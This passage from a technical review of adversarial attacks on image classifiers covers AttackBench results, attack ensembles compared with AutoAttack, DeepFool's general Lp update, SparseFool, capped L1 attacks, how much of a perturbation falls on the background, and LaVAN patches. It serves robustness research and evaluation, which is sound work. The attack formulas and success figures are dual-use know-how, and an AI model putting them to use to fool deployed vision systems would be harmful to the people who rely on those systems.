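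The benchmark also exposed errors. DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library crashed on batches containing an image whose label equalled the number of classes. Foolbox's L0 version of FMN, which limits how many values change, crashed during its projection step.

DeepFool in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox ran without crashing, but it used the entire budget on the undefended network and changed the label of only 78% of the images, compared with 100% for Foolbox's version. The toolbox's tiny overshoot is a possible cause.

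One set of entries does not fit the definition of the score. On the network with no defence, TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass, computed no gradients and had a success rate of 5.2%, yet the benchmark gives it a score of 66.2%. An attack that fails on nearly every image should score close to zero, so the scores of implementations with low success rates may be unreliable. The Foolbox DeepFool results do not have this problem, since that version nearly always succeeded.

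Nearly all of the best attacks normalised the gradient, so that its size did not determine the size of the step, and the top-ranked ones also reduced their step size during the search. Reducing the step size agrees with the calculation for DDN, in which small steps keep the direction error from growing on a sharply curved boundary.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

No attack in AttackBench found the shortest perturbation for every image, so running several and keeping the shortest result gives a tighter upper bound on the minimum. AutoAttack, the usual standard for testing robustness, combines four attacks: two versions of APGD, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and a black-box attack called Square. However, it checks whether any of them succeeds within a fixed perturbation size, rather than searching for the smallest perturbation.

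Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced the targeted version of APGD in this set with SuperDeepFool, a minimum-norm attack. On six CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial perturbations, with a limit of 0.5, the new set used between a quarter and two-thirds fewer gradients. It left fewer images correctly classified on four networks and the same number on one. On the sixth, the share correctly classified rose from 67.6% to 68.4%, so the new set missed some images that the old one had fooled.

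*Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, builds ensembles only from minimum-norm attacks. Its L2 pool contains ALMA, DDN, FMN, PDGD, a related primal-dual attack and a new version of APGD. The new APGD searches for the shortest perturbation in one run by shrinking and expanding its radius, much as FMN does. Most attacks in the pool can restart from five random points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

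A greedy procedure divides a total budget of passes among these options. Starting from zero, it repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack most improves the average optimality score per extra pass. For budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, the researchers chose the allocation on 17 robust networks, then tested it on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network.

The 4,000-pass L2 ensemble gives 1,000 passes to ALMA, 1,400 to PDGD and 1,600 to the new APGD. DDN and FMN receive none, even when the budget is 12,000 passes, although DDN led AttackBench's ranking. The procedure favors attacks that find shorter perturbations on images where the others do poorly, so a good attack adds little if the rest of the ensemble does equally well on the same images. ALMA's mix of strong and weak results in AttackBench suits it to an ensemble, where other attacks can make up for its failures.

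On the 13 test networks, the ensembles' L2 scores averaged 98.8% with 4,000 passes and 99.6% with 12,000, compared with 97.1% for AutoAttack. The smaller ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks. This comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because the score compares each attack with the best result from their own pool. AutoAttack also doesn't give the length of each perturbation, so the researchers ran it at ten length limits and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve bends upwards, those lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker.

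A second test avoids both problems by comparing the attacks at AutoAttack's usual limits, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. All three ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks. With 12,000 passes, they lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network whose accuracy under attack fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Each extra success is an actual adversarial perturbation, so AutoAttack had overestimated this network's robustness, and the true figure may be lower than 15.5%.

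AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 passes per image on the test networks, so the 12,000-pass ensemble used more computation, but the 4,000-pass ensemble often used less. The advantage over AutoAttack was also limited to some norms. In the L-infinity norm, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average at its usual limit.

Comparing networks over the full curve of accuracy against perturbation limit sometimes changes which one looks more robust. At an L2 limit of 0.5, AutoAttack left one CIFAR-10 network with 71.1% accuracy and another, trained against three norms at once, with 58.9%. At larger limits the second network was more accurate, and it came out slightly ahead over the whole curve. Seventeen of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's L2 ranking as the limit changed.

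*Adversarial Frontiers* suggests using the low-compute ensemble to reject weak defences early. A new network can be rejected if its curve after 4,000 passes lies below an established network's curve after 12,000, because further attacks can only lower the new network's curve. But the established network's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it below the new network's. Early rejection therefore reliably predicts the result of the full ensemble test, but proving that the established network is more robust would require a lower bound for that network. *Adversarial Frontiers* also acknowledges that its pool, which contains only gradient-based white-box attacks, cannot faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients.

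## How the choice of norm spreads the change over the pixels

Most of the attacks described so far minimise the L2 norm, but DeepFool and several later attacks can also minimise other norms. The norm determines how the change is spread over the pixels, and for a linear classifier there is an exact formula for this.

### DeepFool's update for any norm

For any $p \geq 1$, the $L_p$ norm of a perturbation is

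$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |r_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p$ to 1 or 2 gives the L1 and L2 norms, and the L-infinity norm is the limit as $p$ grows. Whatever the norm, a perturbation reaches a linear classifier's boundary if $w \cdot r = -f(x)$. For L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality identified the shortest solution. Hölder's inequality does the same for every $p$:

$$|w \cdot r| \le \|w\|_q\,\|r\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

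No perturbation that reaches the boundary can therefore have an $L_p$ norm below $|f(x)| / \|w\|_q$, the distance that FMN uses to set its radius. To attain this minimum, the two sides must be equal. According to *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025), that happens when $|r_i|^p$ is proportional to $|w_i|^q$ (the signs must also match). Taking the $p$-th root makes $|r_i|$ proportional to $|w_i|^{q/p}$, and $q/p$ equals $q - 1$. The shortest perturbation is then

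$$r_i = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_q^q}\,|w_i|^{q-1}\,\text{sign}(w_i).$$

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits this result to a 1997 proof by Melachrinoudis. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use it as DeepFool's general update, replacing $w$ with the gradient difference at the current point.

The exponent $q - 1$ controls how the change spreads:

- For L2, the exponent is 1, so each pixel changes in proportion to its gradient.
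- For L-infinity, $q = 1$ and the exponent is 0, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the same amount, $|f(x)| / \|w\|_1$.
- As $p$ falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, until only the pixel with the largest gradient changes. If several pixels tie for the largest gradient, any split between them has the same L1 norm.

Under L1, a unit of change adds the same amount to the norm on every pixel, so the smallest perturbation puts all the change where it affects the score most. Under L2, a further change to a pixel adds more to the norm the more that pixel has already changed, which favours spreading the change over many pixels. Under L-infinity, once one pixel has changed by some amount, all the others can change by that amount without increasing the norm. DeepFool's L-infinity step has the same pattern of equal changes as the fast gradient sign method.

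The norm can also change which class DeepFool steps towards. Suppose the predicted class scores 1 higher than each of two other classes, and the gradient differences are $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ for the first and $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ for the second. In the L2 norm, the boundaries are 1/3 and 1/4 away, so the second is nearer. In the L1 norm, the distances are 1/3 and 1/2, so the first is nearer.

### An example with four pixels

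In this example, a grey image has four pixels, the first two on the object and the last two in the background. The gradient is $(4, 2, 2, 1)$ and the score is 0.5. All the gradient entries are positive, so the perturbation must darken pixels. The table gives the size of each change and the norms of the resulting perturbation. Effective support, the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, equals $n$ when $n$ pixels change by the same amount and falls towards 1 as one pixel dominates.

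| Norm minimised | Changes | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Effective support | Background share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.125, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 0% |
| $p = 1.5$ | 0.099, 0.025, 0.025, 0.006 | 0.154 | 0.105 | 0.099 | 2.2 | 6% |
| L2 | 0.08, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 3.2 | 20% |
| L-infinity | 0.056, 0.056, 0.056, 0.056 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 4 | 50% |

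For L2, the squared gradient entries sum to 25, so each pixel changes by $0.5/25 = 0.02$ times its gradient entry. For L-infinity, the entries sum to 9, so each pixel changes by $0.5/9$. For L1, only the first pixel changes, by $0.5/4$.

Values of $p$ between 1 and 2 give intermediate results. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested this range on nine network architectures and four datasets. For each value of $p$, they set the maximum length of the perturbation so that the attack cut the network's accuracy to a third of its normal level. They measured how unevenly the change was distributed and how smoothly it varied between neighbouring pixels. Values of $p$ from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness, though the best value depended on the network and the dataset.

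### What the pixel range does to L1

An L1 perturbation makes large changes, so it often reaches the limits on pixel values. Suppose the first pixel in the example has the value 0.05. It can darken by only 0.05, which lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3. The next-largest gradient entry is 2, shared by one object pixel and one background pixel, and darkening either by 0.15 would remove the remaining 0.3. The total L1 norm is 0.20 either way, but the background share is zero if the object pixel changes and 90% if the background pixel does.

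*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) proves that, under a fixed L1 limit $\varepsilon$, the best step for a linear function pushes pixel values to 0 or 1 in order of decreasing gradient size until it has used up $\varepsilon$. If pixel values are random and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, each can move 0.5 on average in the required direction, so the step changes roughly $2\varepsilon$ values or somewhat more. At the common CIFAR-10 limit of 12, that is about 24 of the 3,072 values.

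Clipping pixel values to the valid range after an L1 attack can stop the attack from working. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *SparseFool*, ran the L1 version of DeepFool on VGG-16, an ImageNet network. The attack fooled the network on almost every image by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new values lay outside the valid range. After clipping, only 13% of the images still fooled the network.

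Clipping inside DeepFool's loop did not help either, and the four-pixel example suggests why. The first pixel still has the largest gradient after it turns black, so the next L1 step would darken it further, and clipping cancels that step. The attack can repeat this indefinitely without changing the image.

### SparseFool

SparseFool, which Modas and colleagues designed to solve this problem, uses ordinary L2 DeepFool to find the boundary and an L1 search to choose the pixels. Each round has four steps:

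1. Run L2 DeepFool from the current image to find a point $x_B$ close to the decision boundary.
2. As in SuperDeepFool, compute the gradient difference $w$ at $x_B$ and use the plane through $x_B$ perpendicular to $w$ in place of the boundary.
3. Return to the current image and change the value with the largest entry in $w$ by the amount needed to reach the plane. If this value reaches its limit first, leave it there, exclude it from further changes and move on to the next-largest entry.
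4. When the image reaches the plane, check the label. If it has not changed, start another round from the new image.

Excluding values that have reached their limits prevents the endless loop described above. An L1 perturbation can move the image away from the nearly flat part of the boundary, so the image may reach the plane without changing label. SparseFool therefore aims beyond the boundary by placing the plane at $x + \lambda(x_B - x)$, where $x$ is the current image and $\lambda \geq 1$. A larger $\lambda$ makes success more likely and reduces the number of rounds, but changes more pixels.

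The original experiments compared SparseFool with two earlier attacks. JSMA chooses pixels by how strongly they influence the logits, and the one-pixel attack uses an evolutionary search. Each cell gives the median percentage of pixels changed and the time per image.

| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.66%; 0.14 s | 4.85%; 0.66 s | 9.43%; 310 s |
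| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1.07%; 0.34 s | 2.25%; 6.28 s | 0.15%; 103 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.27%; 0.69 s | 3.91%; 8.73 s | 0.20%; 167 s |

On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack needed to change only one or two of the 1,024 pixels, though it was tested on just 100 images. SparseFool needed 11 to 13, far more than the smallest possible number, but it was faster, which made it practical on ImageNet. It fooled four ImageNet networks on every image by changing between 0.14% and 0.29% of the pixels, in 5 to 10 seconds. Setting a similar number of randomly chosen values to black or full brightness fooled the networks on only 10% to 18% of images.

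A few strongly altered pixels can be easy to see, so Modas and colleagues limited how far each pixel value could move from its original. They report that the number of changed pixels stays almost constant once this limit exceeds about 25 grey levels. The two example photographs in their paper suggest that the limit increases this number more than that finding implies. In one of them, SparseFool changed 0.23% of the pixels with no limit beyond the pixel range, 1.06% with a limit of 30 grey levels and 4.30% with a limit of 10. The attack succeeded at every limit they tried, so it could replace a few large changes with many small ones.

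A network trained to resist perturbations under one norm may remain vulnerable to perturbations under another. To fool a ResNet-18 trained on L-infinity perturbations, SparseFool had to change 2.44% of an image's pixels, about twice as many as for the ordinary network but still only about 25 pixels.

More recent work casts doubt on using a linearisation to choose pixels for such large changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) used the gradient to predict the effect of changing a single pixel at various stages of an attack, then compared this with the actual effect. The correlation between the two was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On two of the ImageNet networks, both trained for robustness, changing the pixels with the largest predicted benefit moved the image further from the boundary on average. The paper's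 attack uses the gradient to propose pixels but keeps a change only if it improves the network's actual loss. In 17 of 18 settings, it beat the standard ensemble of three sparse attacks or came within one percentage point of it. The comparison did not include SparseFool.

### Whether L1 attacks need large changes

L1 attacks tend to produce a few large changes but may not need them. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this by capping the change to any single pixel value while keeping the L1 limit. They used L1 versions of APGD and FMN, as well as SLIDE, a projected-gradient L1 attack that updates only the values with the largest gradients. The L1 limit was 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet.

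The researchers tried caps from 64 grey levels down to 2. For each attack and network, they chose the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. In all 18 combinations of attack and ordinarily trained network, a cap of 32 grey levels or fewer was enough, and the median was 8. At the chosen caps, the median reduction in the largest change was 80%, and effective support nearly tripled. The attacks retained a median of 97% of their success, largely because the researchers only chose caps that retained at least 95%. Requiring 99% instead of 95% raises the median cap from 8 grey levels to 32.

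The linear formula may explain why tight caps weaken an attack so little. With an L1 limit of 20 and a cap of 4 grey levels per value, an attack can reach the L1 limit by changing 1,275 values, less than 1% of a standard ImageNet input. The cap matters only to the extent that the gradient falls off within its 1,275 largest entries, so if these are similar in size, spreading the change over them is nearly as effective as concentrating it on the largest few.

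Capped perturbations might also have looked more spread out because they were shorter. To rule this out, the team reran the uncapped attack on each successfully attacked image, limiting the perturbation's L1 norm to that of the capped perturbation. The table gives medians for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Attack and dataset | Largest change, capped | Largest change, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
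|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90 | 37 |
| SLIDE, CIFAR-10 | 0.126 | 0.285 | 55 | 38 |
| APGD, ImageNet | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,770 | 215 |
| SLIDE, ImageNet | 0.031 | 0.154 | 981 | 502 |

The uncapped attacks succeeded on at least 97% of these images. So two perturbations of the same photograph can have equal L1 norms and both change the label, even though the largest change in one is almost 30 times that in the other.

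As with SparseFool, the attack has to account for the limit while it searches. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16 grey levels, FMN succeeded on 92% of images when it applied the cap at every step, but on 4% when the researchers clipped a finished, uncapped perturbation. APGD's success rates were 92% and 47%. FMN's rate probably fell further because FMN stops just past the boundary, where removing even a little of the perturbation restores the original label.

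Some of the uncapped attacks were weak, so comparing against them understates how much the caps reduce the success rate. APGD fooled a vision transformer on 63.5% of ImageNet images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32 grey levels. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without a cap, so the uncapped attack failed to find perturbations that were available to it. The chosen cap of 4 grey levels gave 67.25%, which is higher than the uncapped rate but only 85% of the highest rate.

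Networks trained on adversarial perturbations gave mixed results. On two networks trained against L-infinity perturbations, APGD lost more than 5% of its successes under every cap. This makes sense because such training targets many small changes, so large ones remain easier to exploit. But SLIDE tolerated a cap of 4 grey levels on one of these networks. Its success rate there was only 6%, compared with 21% for APGD, so its result is weak evidence of what a strong attack would need.

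Shirian and colleagues also compared the original and altered ImageNet pictures using LPIPS and DISTS, two measures of visual difference that rely on neural networks. At the chosen caps, the median LPIPS distance fell by 68% for APGD, 38% for FMN and 26% for SLIDE. The choice of attack mattered as much as the cap, because FMN without a cap had a lower median than APGD with one. Shirian and colleagues did not test the pictures on people and do not claim that the changes are invisible.

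### Position and surroundings

An $L_p$ norm determines how many small changes weigh against a few large ones, but it does not depend on where the changes are in the image, so rearranging the entries of a perturbation leaves it unchanged. If the gradient in the four-pixel example were $(1, 2, 2, 4)$ instead of $(4, 2, 2, 1)$, the minimal L2 perturbation would still have length 0.10, but its background share would rise from 20% to 80%. The minimal L1 perturbation would move entirely from the object to the background.

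On a real photograph, where the changes fall depends on the network's gradients and, especially for L1, on how far each pixel value can move. Modas and colleagues found that SparseFool's changes to animal pictures often clustered around the head but in many cases also spread to other parts of the image. They based this on examples and did not count how many changes fell on the animal.

The norm doesn't depend on the surrounding pixels either. Darkening one pixel by 0.08 adds the same amount to it in a clear sky as in patterned fur. An attack can take position into account only through an additional rule, such as a mask that restricts changes to the object or a separate weight for each pixel.

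## Why the perturbation reaches beyond the object

The search for a minimal perturbation does not use the object's location, so it changes any pixel that affects the logits, including one in the sky behind a bird. In most networks, almost every pixel affects the logits.

### The background share

A minimal L2 perturbation $r$ is normally parallel to $w$, the gradient of the logit gap at the boundary. Let $B$ be the set of pixel values outside a mask drawn around the object. The background share is

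$$b = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} r_i^2}{\sum_i r_i^2} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} w_i^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The two fractions are equal because $r = c\,w$ and the constant $c^2$ cancels. For a linear classifier, $b$ is also the fraction of the logit gap that the background pixels close, since each pixel value contributes $w_i r_i = c\,w_i^2$. An attack that left the background unchanged would therefore have to change the object more to close the gap.

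The share depends on the size of the object as well as on the gradient. If the background fills a fraction $a$ of the image, and the mean squared gradient is $k$ times as large on the object as on the background, then

$$b = \frac{a}{a + k(1 - a)}.$$

With $k = 4$ and an object that fills a fifth of the picture, $b$ is 0.5, so half of the perturbation can lie outside the object even when it is denser on the object.

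A similar score exists for attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output. *AIM* (2025) uses the Energy Pointing Game score, the fraction of a map's "energy" that lies inside the object mask. If the map's values are the squared entries of $w$, this score is $1 - b$.

Both numbers depend on the mask. A bounding box counts the background in its corners as part of the object, which lowers $b$. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses two finer masks, one from a segmentation network and one from a prediction of where people look. In the second, a part of the object that few people look at can count as background.

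### How background pixels influence the logits

In a convolutional network, each unit sees only a window of the image, called its receptive field, but this window widens from layer to layer. A $3 \times 3$ filter adds one unit of the previous layer on each side, and each halving of the resolution doubles how many pixels that unit represents. Adding up the layers of ResNet-18 gives a final window 435 pixels wide, almost twice the width of the standard 224-pixel input. Pixels near the edge of the window usually have less influence than central ones, but a unit centred on the object still receives some input from the background.

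The network then averages its last feature map over all positions (49 in ResNet-18), so a feature detected in the sky counts as much as the same feature detected on the bird. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and combine them through attention, which can pass information between any two patches.

A toy experiment in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) shows how architecture shapes the perturbation. The training set consisted of two images, a vertical black stripe and a horizontal one, both on grey. To change one class into the other, the attack on a fully connected network produced a single stripe in the centre, where the stripe had always been in training. The attack on a convolutional network produced repeated stripes, and the attack on a vision transformer produced square patches. The paper links the repeated stripes to shift-invariance,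 which means responding to a pattern the same way wherever it appears. If a stripe anywhere is evidence for the other class, the smallest perturbation that adds enough evidence puts faint stripes in many places, including empty ones.

### What networks learn from settings

The background of a photograph also helps networks classify the object, because objects tend to appear in typical settings. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured this with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. Networks they trained on pictures with the object removed still classified about 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

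To test ordinary networks, the team pasted each object onto a background from another picture. Networks trained on the full ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. For networks trained only on the nine classes, the difference was 13 to 22 points. Both sets of images were made by pasting, so comparing them controls for the effect of pasting.

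Some backgrounds caused far more errors than the average one. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network output the background's class. The network needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. More accurate networks tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, so these numbers from 2020 probably overstate how much later networks depend on backgrounds.

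Replacing a whole background is a huge change compared with a minimal perturbation. Noise is closer, and Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise to either the object or the background, using hand-drawn masks for about 26,000 images. With $a_{fg}$ for the accuracy under noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ for the accuracy under noise on the background and $\bar{a}$ for their mean, they defined relative foreground sensitivity as

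$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}.$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that mean accuracy. If accuracy is 90% with background noise and 70% with object noise, the score is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. A negative score means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object.

On average, networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but this varied greatly by class. For ships, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the ship, and attribution maps highlighted water and coasts. As the noise increased, vision transformers became relatively less sensitive to the background, while ResNets hardly changed. ResNets trained on adversarial perturbations had the lowest sensitivity to the object relative to the background. Moayeri and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since earlier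 work had linked reliance on backgrounds to adversarial vulnerability. A robust network's larger minimal perturbations therefore may not stay on the object.

These scores do not give $b$, although for very weak noise they would be closely related to it. Independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on one region shifts a linear logit gap by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|w_{\text{region}}\|_2$, so the ratio of the background noise's effect to the object noise's effect would be $\sqrt{b/(1-b)}$. But the weakest noise in the study had a standard deviation of 30 grey levels, which is too large for a linear approximation to be reliable.

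Filling in the background with a plain colour raises another difficulty, because the fill is itself a background. When Moayeri and colleagues turned backgrounds grey, adversarially trained ResNets were among the networks that lost the most accuracy, which could be due to either the missing setting or the unfamiliar grey. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three fills for its object-only control images: black, white, and random noise with a frequency spectrum like that of natural scenes.

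### The cost of leaving the background alone

An attack can spare the background by setting the background entries of $w$ to zero before each step. For a linear classifier, let $w_O$ be the part of $w$ on the object, so that $\|w_O\|_2^2 = (1-b)\|w\|_2^2$. The shortest object-only perturbation is the projection formula with $w_O$ in place of $w$, and its length is

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w_O\|_2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-b}} \cdot \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

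It is therefore $1/\sqrt{1-b}$ times as long as the unrestricted minimum. By the same argument, a background-only perturbation is $1/\sqrt{b}$ times as long.

| Background share $b$ | Object-only length | Background-only length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 3.16 | 1.05 |

In the earlier example with four pixels and gradient $(4, 2, 2, 1)$, $b$ is 0.2. The object-only perturbation changes the first two pixels by 0.10 and 0.05 instead of 0.08 and 0.04. Its length rises from 0.100 to 0.112, a 12% increase, even though the background accounted for a fifth of the original perturbation's squared norm. The increase becomes large only when most of the gradient lies outside the object.

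The increase in size from confining the perturbation to the object also depends on the norm. In the L-infinity norm, the sum of the absolute gradient entries falls from 9 to 6, so the largest change to any pixel rises by 50%. In the L1 norm, the size does not increase, because the one pixel that changes is already on the object.

For a real network, the object-only minimum is never shorter than the unrestricted one, but it can be longer or shorter than the formula gives. A curved boundary can change it in either direction. Having several classes can shorten it, since another class's boundary may be nearer once only object pixels can change. Pixel limits can lengthen it, because the object pixels have to change more and so reach black or white sooner.

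Two studies of masks as a defence are consistent with the direction of this effect. *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that networks trained on object pixels alone resisted adversarial images better. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) tested background removal, which in effect deletes the part of the perturbation outside the object, against the fast gradient sign method. It found a marked gain in robustness with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Both describe their results as upper bounds on the benefit because they assume a correct mask, whereas a real defence would have to compute the mask from the attacked image.

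### Attacks confined to the background

An attack can also leave the object untouched. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) allowed no change inside the object's bounding box and only small changes outside it. Inception v3's average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002. The test covered a limited number of images, and the boxes were imperfect, so a few of the altered pixels may have belonged to the object.

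*Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) ran a similar test without access to gradients. Changing only pixels outside the object's bounding box fooled three networks on 90.1%, 93.8% and 94.7% of images. Attacking the whole image succeeded more often and needed fewer queries, as one would expect if a background-only perturbation needs a larger norm.

The background is less useful to an attack that can change only one pixel. On CIFAR-10, *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) found that one-pixel attacks did about as well on the object alone as on the whole image, and significantly worse on the background alone. This suggests that the most influential single pixels usually lie on the object. An L2 attack, by contrast, can add up weak effects over a large background.

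Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, confined the change to a clearly visible patch of 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area. They placed it near a corner to keep it off the main object. For each combination of image, target class and corner, they adjusted the patch step by step to raise the target's logit and lower that of the currently predicted class. When the patch could take any value, including values that an image file can't store, Inception v3 chose the target with at least 90% confidence in 79% of the trials and stopped predicting the original label in 98%.

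These patches worked only in the exact position the attack had computed them for. Shifting a patch by one pixel restored the original label with high confidence. The researchers then trained patches on many images and positions at once, for 14 target classes. With valid pixel values, these patches made the network classify new images as the target class in 74.1% of attempts and as any wrong class in 78.9%.

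LaVAN shows that changing a small part of the background can make a classifier mislabel an image even when the object is untouched, but it provides little evidence about minimal perturbations. The patch contains 5,292 colour values. If their root-mean-square change is 0.3, the perturbation's L2 norm is about 22, more than 200 times the median of 0.09 that SuperDeepFool needed on an ordinary ResNet-50.

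In another LaVAN test, Karmon and colleagues started from a patched image and followed the gradient over the whole picture until the original label returned. In a picture of a killer whale that the network had labelled a baseball, many of the changes fell outside the patch and accentuated the whale's body. In some other pictures, most of the changes fell outside the patch. So even when an error comes entirely from one corner, the gradient spreads the correction over the picture.

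### Averaging perturbations over many networks

The perturbation that DeepFool finds for one network looks like noise to a person, both on the object and around it. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether it contains a hidden pattern. They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, with DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and the Basic Iterative Method, which repeats small fast-gradient-sign steps. For each photograph and attack, they computed a perturbation for every pairing of 270 networks with ten slightly noisy copies of the image, then averaged all 2,700 perturbations.

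The averaged perturbations showed shapes resembling the object with the sign reversed, so adding them to the photograph lowers the contrast of the object's features. To measure the resemblance, the team inverted and rescaled the perturbations and used VGG-16, a network outside the 270, to classify them as images. VGG-16 chose the correct class out of 20 for 5.0% of DeepFool's single-network perturbations, which is chance level, and for 38.0% of the averaged ones. People identified 80.7% of the averaged perturbations from the Basic Iterative Method, but the team did not test people on DeepFool's.

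Averaging works because it cancels whatever differs from network to network. Suppose each perturbation consists of a part common to all networks and an independent part three times as long. Averaging over 270 networks divides the independent part's length by about 16, leaving it less than a fifth as long as the common part. An earlier version of the study, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), describes the effect as minimising "the background noise". Much of a single network's perturbation outside the object seems to be specific to that network.

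The network-specific part can still affect the network it came from. The team kept only the signs of each perturbation and used them to shift every pixel value up or down by 0.02, or about five grey levels. DeepFool's perturbations for ResNet-50 cut that network's accuracy from 83.0% to 4.5%, but cut the average accuracy of three other networks only from 81% to 68%. The averaged perturbations cut the accuracy of those three networks to 15%.

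Menn and colleagues then used object masks to split the averaged perturbations. Across the three attacks, the object part alone reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%. The background part alone reduced it to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background made up about 55% of the image area and, with every value changed equally, the same share of the squared norm. When they averaged over networks without the noisy copies and raised the change to 0.1 per value, the object part reduced accuracy to 11.3%, while accuracy with the background part levelled off at about 61%.

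This is good evidence that the direction shared by many networks acts mainly through the object. It does not measure how much of a minimal perturbation lies in the background, because taking signs discards the size of each change and averaging removes most of the network-specific part. For the same reasons, the test probably understates how much the background part of a DeepFool perturbation helps fool the network it was computed for.

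Requiring one perturbation to work on many images has a similar effect to averaging over networks. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) computed single perturbations that make a network classify images of a whole class, such as ostriches, as another class, and regular geometric patterns emerged in the perturbations. They argue that a perturbation for one image carries information about only that image, so it is a poor guide to what the network has learned in general.

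### Measurements with object masks

The nearest thing to a direct measurement of the background share comes from Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*. Their attack maximises a margin loss minus a penalty on the L2 norm. A segmentation network supplied the probability $p_i$ that pixel $i$ belongs to the object, and they compared the average size of the change in the two regions:

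$$\text{F2B} = \frac{\sum_i |r_i|\,p_i \,/ \sum_i p_i}{\sum_i |r_i|(1-p_i) \,/ \sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

The average ratio was 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.16 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Object pixels therefore changed more on average, but only 16% more on ImageNet-100. When the researchers penalised LPIPS instead of the L2 norm, the ratios fell to 1.42 and 1.06. They suggest that the internal layers LPIPS uses respond mainly to the object, so background changes add less to the penalty.

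F2B can be roughly converted to the background share if the changes in both regions have the same distribution apart from their scale. The ratio of mean squared changes is then F2B squared, which replaces $k$ in the formula above.

| Dataset | $b$, background fills 50% | $b$, background fills 70% | Object-only cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 1.16 to 1.35 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.32 to 1.65 |

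These values are only rough estimates. The attack used a fixed schedule of penalties and did not search for the minimum, a network produced the masks, and squaring an average ratio is not the same as averaging the squares. The paper also does not state which network was attacked for this measurement.

In published pictures, a perturbation can look concentrated on the object even when much of it lies in the background, because the eye notices where a change is densest, not how much is spread over the rest of the picture. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), perturbations of a goose and a dog "highly target the main object" on both convolutional networks and plain vision transformers. These two examples are too few to establish a general pattern, and they are compatible with a large background share.

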